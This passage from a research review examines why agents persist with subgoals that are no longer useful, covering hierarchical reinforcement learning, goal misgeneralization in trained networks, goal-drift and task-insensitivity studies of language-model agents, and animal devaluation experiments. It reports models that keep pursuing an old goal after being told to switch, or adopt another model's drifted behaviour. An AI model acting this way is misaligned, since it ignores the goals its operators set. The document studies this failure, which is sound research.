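These remedies all accept a trade-off, because the commitment that speeds up learning also becomes part of what the agent learns to do. *Learning with Options that Terminate Off-Policy* (Harutyunyan, Vrancx and colleagues, 2017) separates the commitment used in training from the commitment the agent learns. The agent runs its options with one termination condition, $\zeta$, and learns their values for another, $\beta$. It can finish every option during training while it learns what each option would be worth if it could stop at any step.

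They first prove that ending options more often never makes the final solution worse, provided the options' policies stay the same and the agent always chooses the best option. Under these conditions, if $\beta$ is at least as high as $\zeta$ everywhere, the values under $\beta$ are at least as high as those under $\zeta$. During learning, however, more choices also mean more opportunities for error, so they expect some commitment to help in complex tasks.

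Their algorithm, Q(β), calculates a correction at each step as if the option ended with probability $\beta$. It then passes the correction back along the option's path, multiplying it at each state by

$$1 - \beta_o(s) + \beta_o(s)\,\mu(o \mid s)$$

If the policy over options would have chosen $o$ again in that state, the factor is 1 and the whole correction passes through. Otherwise, the factor is $1-\beta$ and only that share of the correction passes through, because an agent free to stop might have left the option there.

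This corrects stale values faster. In the key example, one-step updates with $\alpha = 1$ needed twelve trips to the key before the agent stopped making them. Q(β) with full commitment in training needed two, because it can pass a correction back along a whole option at once. The values it learns are still those of an agent that may turn back at any step.

Harutyunyan and colleagues tested this in a grid with the goal in a corner and four options, each of which moved the agent in one direction until it reached the border. Small cliffs along the border carried a penalty, so the best route stayed inside the grid, where an agent that always finished its options could not follow it. They compared Q(β) with an agent that stopped options as often in training as in use, and with one that committed fully in training and could stop early only in use. Only Q(β) did better than the best route available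 to an agent that always finished its options. The result for the agent that committed fully in training fits Dietterich's warning about switching suddenly from full commitment to greedy execution.

In a second task, the agent had to guide a ball through obstacles, using options that led to badly placed landmarks. Training with longer options again improved the results. An intermediate $\beta$ worked best over training as a whole, but $\beta = 1$ did slightly better at the end. This time, the agent that could stop options early in use but not in training did about as well as Q(β). Harutyunyan and colleagues suggest that this agent's approximate value function, which generalizes between nearby states, may have supplied values it had not learned directly.

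They also cite Ryan's (2002) remark that persisting with an option is a kind of exploration, which is another reason to commit to options during training but not in use.

### When a switching cost justifies going on

A penalty for interrupting an option can also justify some persistence after learning. If the penalty is $c$, an agent that is 2 steps from the key when it finds out about the chest should turn back only if $c$ is below 4, the gain from turning back.

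A leaked pseudo-reward has the same threshold, so one walk isn't enough to tell a switching cost of 5 from a leak of 5. Starting the agent in that cell with no option running separates these two causes as well, because an agent with a switching cost then has nothing to switch from and leaves at once.

The threshold of 4 for a switching cost assumes that finishing the option avoids the cost. Suppose instead that the agent loses $c$ each time an option ends and it has to choose another. If it continues, it will have to choose again on the key's cell, for a return of $-3 - c$. If it turns back, it makes that choice now, for a return of $1 - c$. Turning back is better by 4 however large $c$ is, so the cost of deliberation doesn't justify finishing this walk. An extra cost for switching early, such as having to undo earlier work, would justify finishing if it exceeded 4.

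The two versions of the deliberation cost lead to different choices here. If the update counts only the next switch, the agent learns to continue whenever $\eta$ is more than 4. If it counts all future switches, the value of continuing already includes the cost of choosing again at the key. That cancels the cost of switching now, so the agent learns to turn back. *When Waiting is not an Option* acknowledges that the simpler version ignores later switches and can miss chances to lower the total cost.

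The agent may also incur a penalty for checking whether the chest is empty. Suppose the penalty is $c$, the chest is empty with probability $q$, and the agent will otherwise find out at the key without a penalty. Checking is worthwhile from 2 steps away if $4q$ is more than $c$, and at the start if $8q$ is. With a 10% chance of an empty chest, checking is worthwhile for a penalty of up to 0.8 at the start but only 0.4 halfway, so if the agent checks at all, it should do so before it sets out.

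### A habit of fetching the key

The same reasoning applies across many tasks. Suppose the chest is full in a share $p$ of tasks, and planning costs $h$ per task but always leads to the right choice. An agent that fetches the key out of habit saves $h$ every time. When the chest is empty, it finds out at the key and leaves, which costs it 8 points compared with leaving at once. The habit therefore pays if

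$$h > 8\,(1-p)$$

An agent could also adopt the habit of always leaving, which gives up 5 points whenever the chest is full. With a planning cost of 2, the average returns are:

| Share of tasks with a full chest | Always fetch the key | Always leave | Plan each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.7 | 3 | 5.5 |
| 0.7 | 4.1 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 0.3 | −1.1 | 3 | 2.5 |

Fetching the key is the best policy if $p$ is above 0.75, leaving is best if $p$ is below 0.4, and planning is best in between. At $p = 0.9$, an agent that always fetches the key makes a useless trip in one task out of ten, which is still better than planning each time. An observer who saw only that one task would see persistence, but the agent would be using a sensible policy for the tasks it normally faces.

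Klissarov and colleagues describe a similar trade-off for learned options in general. Discovering options takes computation and often extra experience. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the agent reuses the options and how well they fit later tasks. In one of their examples, a trained skill for opening doors saves an agent from learning the movements again, but may fail on a stuck door that needs an unusual push.

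This defence of persistence depends on $p$, which can fall while the habit stays the same. If $p$ drops from 0.9 to 0.5, the agent that always fetches the key averages 2 points less per task than a planning agent. Its average return also falls from 6.7 to 1.5, but that alone doesn't show that the habit is at fault, because a planning agent's average would also fall, from 5.5 to 3.5, as full chests became rarer.

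Every trip to the key shows the agent whether the chest is full, so it could keep a running estimate of $p$ and move it a twentieth of the way towards each new observation. After the drop, the estimate would take about ten tasks on average to fall below 0.75, and the agent would lose about 20 points in total over that time. But an agent that saves effort by not reconsidering its habit may never use these observations, and then the loss continues indefinitely. An agent with the habit of always leaving doesn't collect them at all.

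A fixed deliberation cost can go out of date in the same way. *When Waiting is not an Option* notes that the cost's effect depends on its size relative to the values in the task, so tasks with higher rewards need a higher cost. Suppose a designer sets the margin to 1 in the key example, where an agent 2 steps from the key gains 4 by turning back. If every reward and penalty then shrinks to a tenth, the gain falls to 0.4, which is below the margin, so the agent finishes the useless walk even though the best route hasn't changed.

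## Tests of trained networks and language-model agents

Fetching the key was a useful habit because the chest was usually full. A neural network can learn a similar habit from training alone, because training strengthens whatever behaviour led to reward, including the intermediate steps. The networks below have no separate options or labelled pseudo-rewards, so researchers cannot check directly for a leak. Instead, they take something that used to be useful, make it useless, and test whether the agent still pursues it.

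If an agent keeps pursuing an object that is no longer useful, it may have come to pursue that object for its own sake, but there are simpler explanations. The object may attract the agent just because it stands out. The agent may be repeating a pattern from earlier steps, it may plan badly, or its instructions may be unclear. How much we can learn from an experiment depends on which of these explanations its controls rule out.

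### Keys and chests

In 2019 Barnett proposed a maze that could distinguish an agent pursuing a means from one pursuing an end. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) built it from an existing video game in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The maze contains keys and chests. The agent adds a key to its inventory by walking onto it, and opens a chest by reaching it while holding a key, which uses up the key. The agent gets a reward for each chest it opens and nothing for keys.

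Langosco and colleagues trained a network for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated mazes with twice as many chests as keys. Every key could open a chest, so collecting every key was a good way to earn reward. They then tested the network, without further training, in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, where half the keys were useless.

The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Its average return was much lower than in the training mazes. The paper shows the returns as curves and doesn't count the keys, so we can't tell how many spare keys the agent usually took or how far it walked for them.

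Langosco and colleagues say the agent learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that this goal was easier to learn because collecting keys gives more frequent feedback than opening chests, and the two went together in training. Training also did little to discourage detours, because with a discount factor of 0.999, delaying a chest by 20 steps lowers the value of its reward by only about 2%.

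*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a similar environment and states the two candidate goals explicitly. The true goal rewards only chests, while a proxy goal also rewards keys for their own sake. In most mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent behaves much the same under either goal, although the proxy favours collecting keys a little too early. With 10 keys and 3 chests, the proxy leads to long detours for keys, which delay the agent in reaching the chests. Success in the first kind of maze is therefore very weak evidence of which goal an agent has learned.

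This agent received no instructions and had no demonstrations to imitate, so two of the rival explanations don't apply. Distraction is harder to rule out. The game shows the agent's inventory in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys displayed there, which it already held. This behavior fits a network that heads for anything that looks like a key better than one that values having keys.

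Weak planning is another possible explanation. To recognize a spare key, the agent has to compare the keys it holds with the chests that remain. The inventory display supplies the information for this comparison, but the agent never had to make it in training.

In the same paper, Langosco and colleagues ran more controls on another game, CoinRun, where the agent learned to run to the right-hand end of a level instead of to the coin that had always been there. The critic, the part of the network that estimates value, gave high estimates at the end of the level whether or not a coin was visible. When they made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so the agent's behaviour did not match its value estimates. A similar test could show whether the critic's estimate rises when the agent picks up a spare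 key, but the paper doesn't report one.

In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. The paper reports no similar experiment that adds some mazes with spare keys to the training, but *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) has a comparable one with shields. Its agent collects apples in a world with monsters. If a monster runs into an agent with a shield, both the monster and the shield are destroyed, so shields are useless once the monsters are gone.

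In tests, an agent trained on 25-step episodes collected more shields and fewer apples than one trained on 200-step episodes. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had met situations without monsters, and it behaved almost exactly like the 200-step agent. The 25-step agent lacked the experience that would have taught it when to stop collecting shields. The shields' appearance alone can't explain the difference, because they look the same to all three agents.

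### A key without a door

A language model's training text usually includes descriptions of keys, so the model has learned about them before any experiment. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, as an agent in grid worlds. The model saw the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time. They prompted it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible.

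In one version, the agent needs a key to open a locked door that blocks the way to the goal. In another, Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the key. A third version has two equally short paths to the goal, one of which contains a useless key. For this version, they also ran a matched grid without the key. They did about 100 runs of each.

| | Locked door | Key, no door | Two paths, key on one | Two paths, no key |
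|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached the goal | 100% | 98.9% | 71.4% | 75.5% |
| Moves on a shortest path | 98.7% | 97.2% | 76.0% | 74.3% |
| Runs that took the key | 100% | 17.0% | 67.3% | – |

With the door gone, the agent took the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. Only about 3% of its moves were non-optimal, so the 75% refers to few moves. It also needs a baseline, because the share of non-optimal moves that lead towards the key depends on the layout. In the grid of the earlier examples, the best first move towards the exit is north, and only one of the three other directions leads towards the key. If the exit were to the north-east and the key to the south-west, every non-optimal move in open space would bring the agent closer to the key, even if the agent ignored it. Arghal and colleagues don't report how often moves went towards the same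 cell when it was empty.

The share of optimal moves can also understate a long detour. In the earlier grid, an agent that fetches the useless key makes 4 non-optimal moves west, but its 6 moves from there to the exit count as optimal. It scores 60%, although it takes 10 steps and the shortest path takes 2.

In the grid with two paths, taking the key adds no steps, so even a slight preference for it decides the choice. A detour requires a preference strong enough to outweigh the extra steps. The higher figure of 67.3% therefore doesn't show a stronger attraction to the key than the 17% does. It also doesn't show persistence that harms task performance, because an agent that uses the key to choose between equally short paths still follows a shortest path.

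We also can't assume that the agent would have split its runs evenly without the key. The matched grid was the right place to check this, but the paper doesn't report how often the agent took the same path there, only that the routes with and without the key overlapped by about 66% on average. In other experiments, reflecting or rotating a plain grid made no significant difference to the agent's performance, but that doesn't show which of two equally good paths it prefers.

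Arghal and colleagues also say that the key lowered the success rate from 75.5% to 71.4%. With about 100 runs in each group, a 4-point difference could easily be chance.

An unclear instruction may explain part of the attraction to the key. Even when there is no door, the prompt explains how keys and doors work, includes an example grid with both, and stresses that the agent must pick up the key before it can open the door. This rule applies only when a door blocks the path, but a model that applies it too broadly would treat the key as required and so fetch it. Arghal and colleagues could have tested this by leaving out the passage or by adding that the key is useless in this grid.

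They also suggest that the agent goes for the key because the model has learned from its training text that keys are associated with progress in games. To test this, they would need to put a neutral object in the same place, such as a stone with a different letter. If the agent also went for the stone, it would be reacting to anything unusual in the grid. If it went only for the key, the meaning of the word would matter, though this still wouldn't show that the agent values keys for themselves.

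Weak planning probably isn't the main cause in the grid without a door, since the agent handled the harder version with a door almost perfectly. But in the grid with two paths, it failed in about a quarter of runs even without a key. Arghal and colleagues set the model's reasoning effort to low because it otherwise didn't finish reasoning on large, dense grids.

The agent may also misread the grid. In plain grids, Arghal and colleagues trained small networks called probes to reconstruct the agent's map from its internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the reconstructed map, which suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate internal map. They didn't apply these probes to the grids with keys, so they couldn't check whether the agent's map placed the goal near the key.

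Varying the length of the detour would help separate these explanations. An agent that treats the key as worth a fixed number of points should fetch it only when the detour is shorter than some threshold, as in the earlier calculations with a leaked pseudo-reward, while an agent that believes it needs the key should fetch it at any distance. Distraction might also fade with distance, so this test would need the neutral object as well.

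### Told to switch goals

GPT-OSS-20B had to work out the key's usefulness, whereas in *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) the prompt states that one goal serves another and when to stop pursuing the first. The agents manage a hedge fund's portfolio in a simulation that Arike and colleagues built in 2025. In the goal-switching experiments, an agent must first minimize the carbon emissions of its stocks, because a low total will help the fund attract investors. It must notice for itself when the fund's emissions fall below 100 million tonnes per quarter, then immediately switch to maximizing profit and ignore emissions.

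The first phase lasts 16 or 32 steps and the second 10. To measure how far an agent departs from its present goal, Menon and colleagues use a drift score,

$$D = 0.5 - 0.5\,\frac{S - M}{T}$$

where $S$ is the money in stocks that suit the goal, $M$ is the money in stocks that don't, and $T$ is the total budget. If the agent has invested everything, the score is simply $M/T$, the share of money in the wrong stocks.

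GPT-4o-mini, the oldest model in the study, did not reliably switch goals. In one run, it was still buying low-emission stocks two steps after a 32-step first phase ended, to "maintain our emissions target". The newer models consistently recognized that the goal had changed, but some did not fully act on the change. Menon and colleagues also had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini 10 steps into the second phase, with its whole history in their context, and continue for another 10 steps.

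| Model | Drift after its own 16-step phase | Drift after its own 32-step phase | Reliably reached zero after a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Low | Low | Yes, for both lengths |
| GPT-5-mini | Low | Low | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | Low | Low | Only with the 16-step phase |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, standard | Low | Low | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | Low | Clear drift | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard | Clear drift | Clear drift | No |
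| Qwen3-235B | Clear drift | Clear drift | No |

Every run stopped 10 steps after the switch or the takeover, so it is unknown how long the drift would have lasted. Menon and colleagues give the scores as graphs, averaged over at most ten runs, and individual models varied a lot from run to run.

Much of the drift also came from keeping old purchases. When they took over after a 32-step first phase, most models put each new quarterly budget into profitable stocks but did not sell the low-emission stocks already in the portfolio. In one of its own runs, Qwen3-235B correctly stated that profit was now its sole objective and named two old stocks as "prime candidates for sale", but kept them because it had no explicit order to sell.

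The drift score counts this as a failure, which is correct under the instructions because the prompt tells the agent to reallocate its earlier investments. But the agent is no longer pursuing low emissions. Suppose budgets and prices stay the same and an agent follows its second-phase instructions perfectly except that it never sells. After 10 steps of that phase, the old stocks make up 16/26 (62%) of the portfolio if the first phase lasted 16 steps, and 32/42 (76%) if it lasted 32. Menon and colleagues found more drift after longer first phases and suggest that longer contexts may be responsible, but at least part of the increase could come from the larger holdings built up in a longer first phase.

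A score for new purchases alone would separate the two problems. Without one, the best guide is the transcripts, which show that Qwen3-235B did keep pursuing the old goal after some takeovers. In one transcript, it wrote that emissions were already below the target, then recommended the lowest-emission stock "to continue reducing emissions".

Imitation of the earlier context can explain that case, and two other experiments in the paper support this. In the first, profit was the agents' only goal throughout, but the simulation sent them news and messages urging them to care about the environment. The newer models showed practically no drift over 30 steps on their own, but when they took over from a GPT-4o-mini run that had drifted, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted its behaviour. Low emissions had never been a means to another goal in this experiment, so the history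 alone was enough to make these models pursue them.

In the other experiment, each model pursued profit for 15 steps. Menon and colleagues then changed its system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of its context, to ask for low emissions instead. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, and the thinking version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually did too. Profit had been the main goal in this experiment. The two models that kept pursuing it were also the only two that drifted after both lengths of first phase, which suggests that they generally have trouble dropping an established goal, whether it was a means or an end.

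The evidence on unclear instructions is mixed. Menon and colleagues compared their prompt with an earlier one that didn't explicitly say that the budget includes stocks the agent already holds. GPT-5-mini drifted with the earlier prompt but consistently reached the right goal with the newer one. The other models improved slightly or not at all. This comparison used the takeovers under environmental pressure, so it doesn't show how much clearer wording would help after an instrumental phase.

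Weak obedience to the system prompt doesn't explain the results either. When the goal was profit in the system prompt and low emissions in the next user message, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B followed it the next most often, although it was among the models most prone to drift. The Gemini models mostly followed the user, but they had switched readily when the system prompt itself changed.

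An agent that keeps buying low-emission stocks in the profit phase might be responding to outside pressure towards environmental goals. In one goal-switching transcript, Gemini 2.5 Flash receives news about groundwater contamination and demands for climate action during that phase. Menon and colleagues also wrote a prompt that puts profit first and emissions second, but the goal-switching results they report have emissions first. Running both orders without outside pressure would show whether the models resist switching in general or just prefer green stocks.

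They repeated the goal-switching test in a simulated emergency room, where the agent orders a queue of patients. It must first put the most seriously ill at the front, and later put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. After taking over from GPT-4o-mini, all the newer models recovered fully except Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper suggests that this task is simpler than the stock task. Earlier decisions also have less lasting effect, because patients leave the queue and the agent can reorder the rest at every step, while a stock stays in the portfolio until the agent sells it. Persistence is harder to interpret here than with stocks, because a model that continues to favour the seriously ill may also do so because it learned in training to care about patients.

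All these runs took place between December 2025 and February 2026, and GPT-5.1 was the most recent OpenAI model among them.

### Repeating the old task's action

The models that took over from GPT-4o-mini started with a long history of another model's decisions. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) reduce this situation to a single choice and measure how that choice changes as a model trains. They stop a recorded run partway, keep the history and current observation, and replace the task with one for which the next recorded action is wrong. For example, the original task might be to buy a blue shirt, with selecting blue as the next recorded action. If the new task asks for red, an agent that still selects blue has repeated the old task's action.

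The test has 458 such pairs of tasks from three text environments: ALFWorld (household chores), ScienceWorld (simple experiments) and WebShop (an online shop). Liu and colleagues replayed the runs to check that the new task was still achievable. They fine-tuned seven openly available models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, separately for each environment, training them to reproduce the responses in successful recorded runs. The table gives the average share of responses that repeated the old action, calculated from the paper's figures for the individual models.

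| Environment | Before fine-tuning | After 20 updates | After 800 updates | Range across models after 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 2.0% | 7.3% | 29.3% | 14.3–55.0% |
| ScienceWorld | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.8% | 6.6–33.1% |
| WebShop | 5.3% | 5.5% | 14.8% | 7.7–22.9% |

The share rose in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and environment. Fine-tuning teaches the required format, and a response that doesn't follow it counts as not repeating the action, so better formatting could explain part of the rise. But a model should learn the format early, and the share also rose between the 20th and the 800th update in the same 20 combinations. The exception was Qwen3-4B in WebShop, where the share fell slightly.

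These models rarely repeated the old action before fine-tuning, but training on correct demonstrations made them do it more often. Liu and colleagues explain this by noting that a model can predict a recorded action either by checking what the task requires or by continuing the sequence of steps in its context. Both methods give the same answer in the recorded runs, so training on them does not favour the first. Training in the keys-and-chests mazes was ambiguous in a similar way, because an agent could do well either by counting chests or by just collecting keys.

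Measurements of attention, the mechanism by which a language model weights the parts of its input, fit this account. As training went on, the models generally gave less weight to the description of the task and more to the current observation. Attention is indirect evidence, and a weaker test than the repeated actions, because later parts of the text can also carry information about the task.

An unclear instruction is unlikely to be the main cause. The new task is complete and readable, and the repetition still increased when Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on demonstrations that restate the task before each action. In one case, the model correctly restated its task of putting two cellphones in the safe, but then put the phone it was holding in a drawer, as in the old run. Training on all three environments together didn't prevent the increase either.

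Weak planning may still be a factor, because a model can avoid the old action without finding a good one. After the mixed training, Qwen3-8B repeated the old action in 7.2% of its ALFWorld responses and chose the next step of a verified solution in only 13.3%. Some of the other steps it chose may also have been acceptable, but a low rate of repetition doesn't mean that a model has adapted to the new task. In WebShop, where the new task differed in only one option, it repeated the old action in 11.4% of responses and chose the verified step in 77.8%.

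The test also covers only one action. In ALFWorld an agent can take the phone out of the drawer again, so some of these errors might last only a step or two. In WebShop it can correct a wrong option until it makes the purchase, which is final. Because the swap leaves a history that fits the old task, a message saying the task has changed would be a useful control. People who join a job halfway through may also assume the earlier steps were right.

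In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues replaced the task with the meaningless text "xxxx" and told the models that they could ask for clarification. The models included newer ones such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, which was not in the swap test. GPT-5.6-Sol took an action anyway in 81.3% of responses in ALFWorld, 36.7% in ScienceWorld and 94.6% in WebShop. In ALFWorld, the rate was 99.7% when the history suggested a definite next step and 28.9% when the agent still had to choose an object or a destination.

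This shows that the context can lead even a recent model to keep acting without a stated goal, but not that the model would ignore a new goal. When the task is missing, earlier actions are some evidence of what the user wants. Qwen3.5-Plus, for example, noticed that it had just selected grey curtains, assumed that the user must have asked for grey, and bought them. In the swap test, the model doesn't need to guess because it is given the new task.

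If training teaches models to rely on context, a change in training should reduce the repetition. Liu and colleagues tried this by comparing how hard it is for the model to predict the same recorded response under two tasks. Let $L_{\text{old}}$ be the average prediction loss under the response's own task and $L_{\text{new}}$ the loss under a similar but different task. The ratio

$$\rho = \frac{L_{\text{new}}}{L_{\text{old}}}$$

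is high if the response depends on the task and close to 1 if the model would predict it just as well either way. Their method adds a penalty whenever the ratio falls below its value before training, $\rho_0$:

$$0.3\,\max\left(0,\ \log \rho_0 - \log \rho\right)$$

For example, if the ratio starts at 1.5 and falls to 1.2, the penalty is about 0.07. If it stays at 1.5 or rises, there is no penalty.

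With this penalty, Qwen3-8B repeated old actions less often than after ordinary fine-tuning. On kinds of tasks it had not trained on, it completed 47.6% on average, compared with 42.5%. When Liu and colleagues picked the second task at random, the success rate stayed close to that of ordinary fine-tuning, perhaps because a response already looks unlikely under an unrelated task, so the model learns little from the contrast.

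They also trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning, which gives the model no recorded responses to copy. Repetition still increased, so imitating demonstrations can't be the whole explanation. After 200 updates, the repetition rate had risen from 1.4% to 12.6% in ALFWorld, from 0.5% to 2.6% in ScienceWorld and from 10.0% to 34.8% in WebShop. A version of the method for reinforcement learning, which also makes some of the unsuccessful responses less likely under a similar task, lowered the final rates to 8.6%, 1.1% and 28.4%. In WebShop, the model still repeated the old action almost three times as often as before training.

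## Experiments on animals and people

Researchers can't read an animal's reward function from its brain, but they can make a food worthless and see which behaviour continues, a method called devaluation. They can also record brain activity while changing a subgoal and keeping the rest of the task the same. These experiments bear on all three causes of persistence in an agent that knows the task has changed: an option it can't interrupt, an outdated value, and a reward attached to the subgoal itself.

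### A package that jumps

In *A Neural Signature of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Ribas-Fernandes, Solway and colleagues had people use a joystick to steer a truck across a screen, first to a package and then to a house. They based the game on Dietterich's taxi task. A hierarchical agent would treat the package as a subgoal, receiving a pseudo-reward for reaching it and a task reward only for delivering it.

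Such an agent learns from two kinds of error. The reward prediction error measures how much better or worse things have turned out for the whole task than the agent expected. The pseudo-reward prediction error does the same for the subgoal, and the agent calculates it from subgoal values:

$$\delta_g = g + \gamma\,V_g(s') - V_g(s)$$

Here $g$ is 0 until the agent reaches the subgoal. Earlier studies had found responses to reward prediction errors in many brain regions. To look for the other kind of prediction error, Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues made the package jump further from the truck without lengthening the whole trip. They could do this because all points with the same total distance from the truck and the house lie on an ellipse.

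Suppose the package is 4 steps from the truck and the house is another 4 steps from the package. The package then jumps to 6 steps from the truck and 2 from the house. With a discount factor of 0.9, as in the paper's simulations, and a reward of 1 for the delivery, the trip is worth $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$ before and after the jump. With a pseudo-reward of 1 for reaching the package, the subgoal value falls from $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$ to $0.9^6 \approx 0.53$. A hierarchical agent would therefore have a negative prediction error, while an agent without subgoals would have none.

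In the first experiment, nine people made about 190 deliveries each while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. In a third of the trials, the package jumped further from the truck. In another third, it jumped without changing either distance, and in the rest it stayed where it was. Between 200 and 600 milliseconds after a jump, the voltage over the middle of the head was more negative when the package had moved away from the truck than when both distances were unchanged. Disappointing feedback has a similar effect, though that effect usually peaks earlier.

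Thirty other people then played the game in an fMRI scanner, which measures blood oxygen as an indirect sign of brain activity. The anterior cingulate cortex and the anterior insula, two regions that often respond to bad news, were more active the further the jump set back progress to the package. This remained true when Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues controlled for how far the package had moved on the screen. In a third group, the package jumped closer to the truck, and activity rose in the right nucleus accumbens, which often responds to unexpected rewards, but not in the left. This result is weaker than the others because the group had only 14 people.

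### Does the pseudo-reward affect choices?

An ordinary reward prediction error could also explain these brain responses. If people enjoyed reaching the package, they would be disappointed when it moved away. That would be contamination, because the reward for reaching the package would count in the same sum as the reward for the delivery.

Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues tested this with 22 people who chose between two packages before each delivery. The packages differed in distance from the truck and total trip length. People strongly preferred shorter trips, with an average regression coefficient of −7.6. The coefficient for the distance to the package was only −0.16, not significantly different from zero. A model with no reward for the package also fitted the choices better than one with such a reward, by an average factor of 4.31.

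This is the most direct evidence here that people can pursue a subgoal without letting its pseudo-reward influence their choice of what to do. But the test could miss such an influence, because both options included picking up a package. Suppose both trips take 10 steps, one package is 2 steps away and the other is 6, and the pseudo-reward adds 10 points for reaching either package. If people don't discount, both options gain 10 points, so the choice between them doesn't change. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the option with the nearer package gains 8.1 points and the other gains 5.3, so people should prefer the nearer package. The test therefore detects the influence only if people discount noticeably over a few seconds. Their preference for shorter trips doesn't prove that they discount, since they may just dislike the extra joystick movements. A choice between a trip with a useless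 package and a shorter trip without one would avoid this problem.

The package also remained useful throughout these experiments. A brain response to a subgoal shows that the person is tracking it while it serves the task, but not that they would keep pursuing it afterwards.

*Divide and Conquer* (Diuk, Schapiro and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment on whether the brain can track errors at two levels at once. Twenty-eight people each played 120 trials in an fMRI scanner. In each trial, the player chose between two casinos. The chosen casino set a target of 2 to 10 points, and the player then picked two of its four slot machines, each of which gave 0 to 5 points. Reaching the target earned 10 cents, and missing it cost 10 cents.

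The second machine's result also decided whether the player won in the casino, so two prediction errors occurred at the same moment. They could have opposite signs. For example, a player who needs one more point to win 10 cents may expect 3 points from the machine and get only 1. The machine has then given fewer points than expected, but the player has won the money. Diuk and colleagues found that activity in the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, correlated with both errors. This fits an agent that tracks reward separately for its options and for the whole task, as MAXQ-Q does.

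This is still not evidence that subgoal rewards persist after they stop being useful. Points sometimes became useless within a trial, because the first machine could reach a low target on its own. But even if a player's brain responded to surplus points from the second machine, the player could be learning about a machine they might use again, without valuing the points themselves.

Animals may also set their own subgoals. In *Representation learning in the artificial and biological neural networks underlying sensorimotor integration*, a study of mice that moved an object to a reward zone, individual mice used a waypoint on the way to the reward. The study's hypothesis was that the mice gave this waypoint a value of its own, in addition to the water reward. To test whether that value persists after the waypoint stops being useful, an experimenter would have to move the reward so that the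 waypoint was no longer on the way, and wait until the mice had learned this.

### Working for a signal

Research on conditioned reinforcement comes closer to the case of the useless key. A conditioned reinforcer is a signal, such as a light, that an animal will work for because the signal has come before food. The animal may work for the light only because it expects food to follow, or the light may have gained a value that no longer depends on the food. Experimenters can distinguish these possibilities by devaluing the food.

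Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005), in *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation*, carried out this test. Rigoli (2025), in *On the origin of the reward function*, reviews it and describes three stages:

1. Rats repeatedly saw a visual signal followed by sugar dissolved in water.
2. The experimenters gave them the sugar together with lithium chloride, a chemical that makes rats sick. This devalued the sugar.
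3. The rats then had access to a lever. Pressing it produced the signal but no sugar.

If the rats wanted the signal only as a means to sugar, they should not have worked for it. They pressed the lever anyway.

The design rules out two simpler explanations. The lever was new in the third stage, so the rats can't have been repeating an old habit of pressing it. Each press was also a separate choice, so the rats weren't still carrying out a long option they had begun before the devaluation. The remaining explanations are a stale value or a reward attached to the signal.

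Rigoli concludes that the signal had become valuable in itself. He suggests that it first acquired a stored value through a simple learning rule,

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(R - V)$$

where $R$ is the value of the food that follows. This stored value then entered the reward function that the rats used to plan. He considers the objection that a reward function can't contain learned values by definition, and rejects it as too strict, since it would rule out from the start that animals can learn new rewards.

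But the same mechanism also describes a stale value well. The rats learned the signal's value while the sugar was still good. When they later learned that the sugar made them sick, the signal's value could stay the same, because the rule changes it only when the signal appears again. An agent that has learned the chest is empty but hasn't recalculated the key's value is in the same position.

As with the key, more experience should distinguish the two explanations. When the lever produces the signal without food, $R$ is 0, so with a step size of 0.1, a value of 10 would fall to about 3.5 after 10 presses and 1.2 after 20. According to Rigoli, animals do gradually stop working for a signal if no reward ever follows it, which favours the explanation that they store a value that experience can correct.

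This evidence has a weakness, because an animal may stop responding to a signal without losing everything it learned. After ordinary training with food signals, an animal that has stopped responding often starts again in a different chamber or after some time. Rigoli says it is unknown whether conditioned reinforcers also recover. If they do, their value survives the experience that seemed to remove it.

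*Preconditioned cues have no value* supports the idea that a signal needs a stored value before animals will work for it. Animals first learned that one cue comes before another, without any food, and only later that the second cue comes before food. They could then infer that the first cue leads to food, although it had never been followed by anything of value. The first cue did not work as a conditioned reinforcer, so knowing that a signal leads to food isn't always enough to make an animal work for it.

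### When devaluation reaches the signal

Devaluing the food has a different effect on other responses. Animals that have learned that a signal predicts food often show signs of expecting food when the signal appears. Holland found that even after extended training, pairing the food with a toxin reduced rats' responses to its signal. Together with the result from Parkinson and colleagues, this suggests that a rat may stop expecting something good after a signal and still work to see the signal.

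Rigoli also reviews an experiment by Rescorla that used a longer chain. Animals first learned that a visual cue came before food, and then, in a second stage without food, that a tone came before the visual cue. After the experimenter devalued the food, the animals stopped responding to the visual cue but still responded to the tone.

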